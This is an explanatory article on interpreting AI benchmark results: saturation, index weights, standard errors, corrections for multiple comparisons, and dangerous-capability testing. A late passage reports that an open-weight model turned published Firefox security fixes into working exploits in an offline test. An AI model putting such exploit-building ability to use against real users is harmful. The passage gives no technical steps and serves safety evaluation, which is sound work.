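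Artificial Analysis also removed saturated questions within tests. It cut CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, to 40 by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72 percent and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 45 percent. If both would also solve the 30 dropped problems, their scores on all 70 would be 84 and 69 percent. In that case, the cut widens the gap from 15 to 27 points because the average no longer includes 30 problems that both models solve, but it doesn't change the evidence that Astra is better.

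Removing solved questions saves money and makes the scores easier to read, but the index can no longer detect when a new model fails problems its predecessors solved. Occasionally running a small set of old questions would check for such failures.

The new index also changed the apparent distance between open-weight models and the leaders. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi at 46. Three science and knowledge tests account for about 8.5 of those 12 points:

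| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 points |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 points |

Terminal-Bench-Science wasn't in the previous version, so the wider gap mostly reflects a change in the test and is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind since the summer.

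The order at the top also depends on the weights. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra 58 to 57. It is four points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0 and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode's 15 percent weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by 1.2 points, which could put GPT-6 Astra ahead. Neither four-point gap is statistically reliable, because FrontierCode has only 132 tasks and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70. Six models lead at least one of the nine tests.

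A test's subtask scores can be more useful than its total. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Opus 5.5 beats Astra by 68 to 64 overall. Both score 78 on reasoning, so the whole difference comes from knowledge, where Opus scores 58 and Astra 50. With 500 questions, the 8-point knowledge gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

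### Reading one table

The invented table below gives the percentage of correct answers for three models. A company wants to know whether P is better than Q.

| Subtask | Items | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about tables | 400 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| Database queries | 400 | 72 | 81 | 58 |
| Contract questions | 200 | 90 | 88 | 79 |
| Converting records | 50 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Diagrams | 20 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
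| Long calculations | 100 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| Average over subtasks | | 61.8 | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| Average over items | 1,170 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 68.9 |

P leads Q by 4.3 points in the average over subtasks. The diagram subtask contributes 5 points to that lead but has only 20 items, of which P got 12 right and Q got 6. Without that subtask, Q would be slightly ahead, as it already is in the average over items.

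The questions about tables look saturated. If a check finds that about 2 percent of the answer key is wrong, 97 is nearly the highest possible score, and the subtask can't rank these models. It still shows that all three can read a table, which may be all the company needs to know.

Database queries separate the models best. Q leads P by nine points on them, which is about three standard errors, while P's two-point lead on contract questions is well under one standard error. Long calculations are hard for all three models but still informative, because P and Q are clearly better at them than R.

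R is the weakest model on most subtasks, but it beats Q on diagrams by 50% to 30%. With 20 items, that is a difference of only four diagrams and could easily be chance. A reversal like this on several hundred items would need an explanation. It could reflect specialisation, like Fable 5.1's lead over Astra in software, or a marking problem like the one StructEval's XML scores suggest.

Three models of different strength all score exactly 38 on converting records, which suggests a shared ceiling. Someone should read a dozen rejected answers before concluding that the models can't do the task. The long calculations have a different problem. If each has 30 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the models' accuracy per step would be about 94, 93 and 89 percent, so they can do the steps but not reliably enough for long calculations.

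The company should also check that the scores come from comparable settings. On the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best open-weight model.

So the only solid difference between P and Q in the table is that Q writes better database queries. The table gives no good reason to think P is better overall, even though P has the higher headline average.

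### Many comparisons

P's lead on diagrams is two standard errors, which is barely significant by the usual formula. An exact test, which suits small samples better, gives an 11 percent chance that two equally good models would differ by at least that much. Even the result from the usual formula is not convincing, because diagrams had the largest gap of the six subtasks the company looked at.

When two models are equally good, a significance test at the 5 percent level still shows a difference one time in 20. On a table with 44 subtasks, such as StructEval's, the two models would differ "significantly" on about two subtasks. The chance of at least one such false alarm is about 90 percent if the subtasks are independent. With 12 equally good models, there are 66 pairs and 2,904 comparisons, which would produce about 145 false alarms.

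The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With six subtasks, the threshold becomes 0.83 percent. The database result still passes, because a gap that large would arise by chance only 0.25 percent of the time, but the diagram result fails. With 44 subtasks, the threshold is 0.11 percent. Two models scoring around 50 percent on 50 items would then have to differ by about 33 points instead of 20, so the correction also misses many real differences.

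The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and compares the first with 5 percent divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The last result below its threshold and all those before it count as discoveries. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the discoveries to 5 percent, which is reasonable when choosing subtasks to investigate further.

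A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction. If the company had wanted a model for database work from the start, it could have tested that one subtask at the ordinary significance level.

A single model's lowest subtask score calls for the same caution. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent on all 44 subtasks, and each subtask has 50 items. Its lowest score will be about 67 percent on average, by chance alone. A second run on new items would show whether the model is really weaker on that subtask.

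### When one subtask matters more than the average

A single weak score can determine whether a model is usable. A model with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 10 is a poor choice for a job that requires all four skills, but a good one if ordinary software or a person can take over the fourth. The damage a failure causes also matters, so an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong records may be unacceptable whatever its average score, while one that occasionally draws an ugly chart is tolerable.

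For dangerous abilities, one strong score can matter more than the average. A model can help with a cyberattack without being good at everything, and a person may be able to supply whatever it lacks. A general index can miss this kind of strength. Epoch AI says highly specialised models may score low on its general index, the ECI, despite being very capable in their field. The ECI contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index.

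GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, scores 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader, but this middling general score did not mean the model was harmless. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI's researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. On its own in an offline test environment, the model used the fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

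### Saturated tests in safety decisions

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities partly to rule those capabilities out. A low score can support the conclusion that a model does not yet have a capability, if the test is sound and the model had a fair chance to show what it can do. A score near the ceiling can't support that conclusion, because it shows that the model has passed the level the test measures, though not how far beyond that level it is.

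Suppose a developer worries that a model could carry out a month of research alone, and uses a set of one-day tasks as an early warning. A model that completes 10 percent of the tasks is very probably not capable of the month-long project. A model that completes 97 percent may or may not be, and a successor that completes 98 percent could be far more capable than the one-point difference suggests. When scores are this high, the developer has to find a harder test, try the real activity under controlled conditions, or act as if the model has the ability.

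*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. These capabilities could let AI systems speed up their own development.

Low scores need more scrutiny in safety tests than elsewhere, because the usual faults make a model look less capable than it is, which can hide a dangerous ability. These faults include broken marking rules, refusals and poor harnesses. For example, the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 made GPT-6 Astra look less capable than it was. Small tests are also weak evidence that a model can't do something. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a set, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 86 percent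 of the time.

Direct trials avoid the ceiling of a fixed test, but their failures are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's researchers could not get GLM 5.3 to do to Chrome what it had done to Firefox, and they say better prompting or a stronger model could change that.
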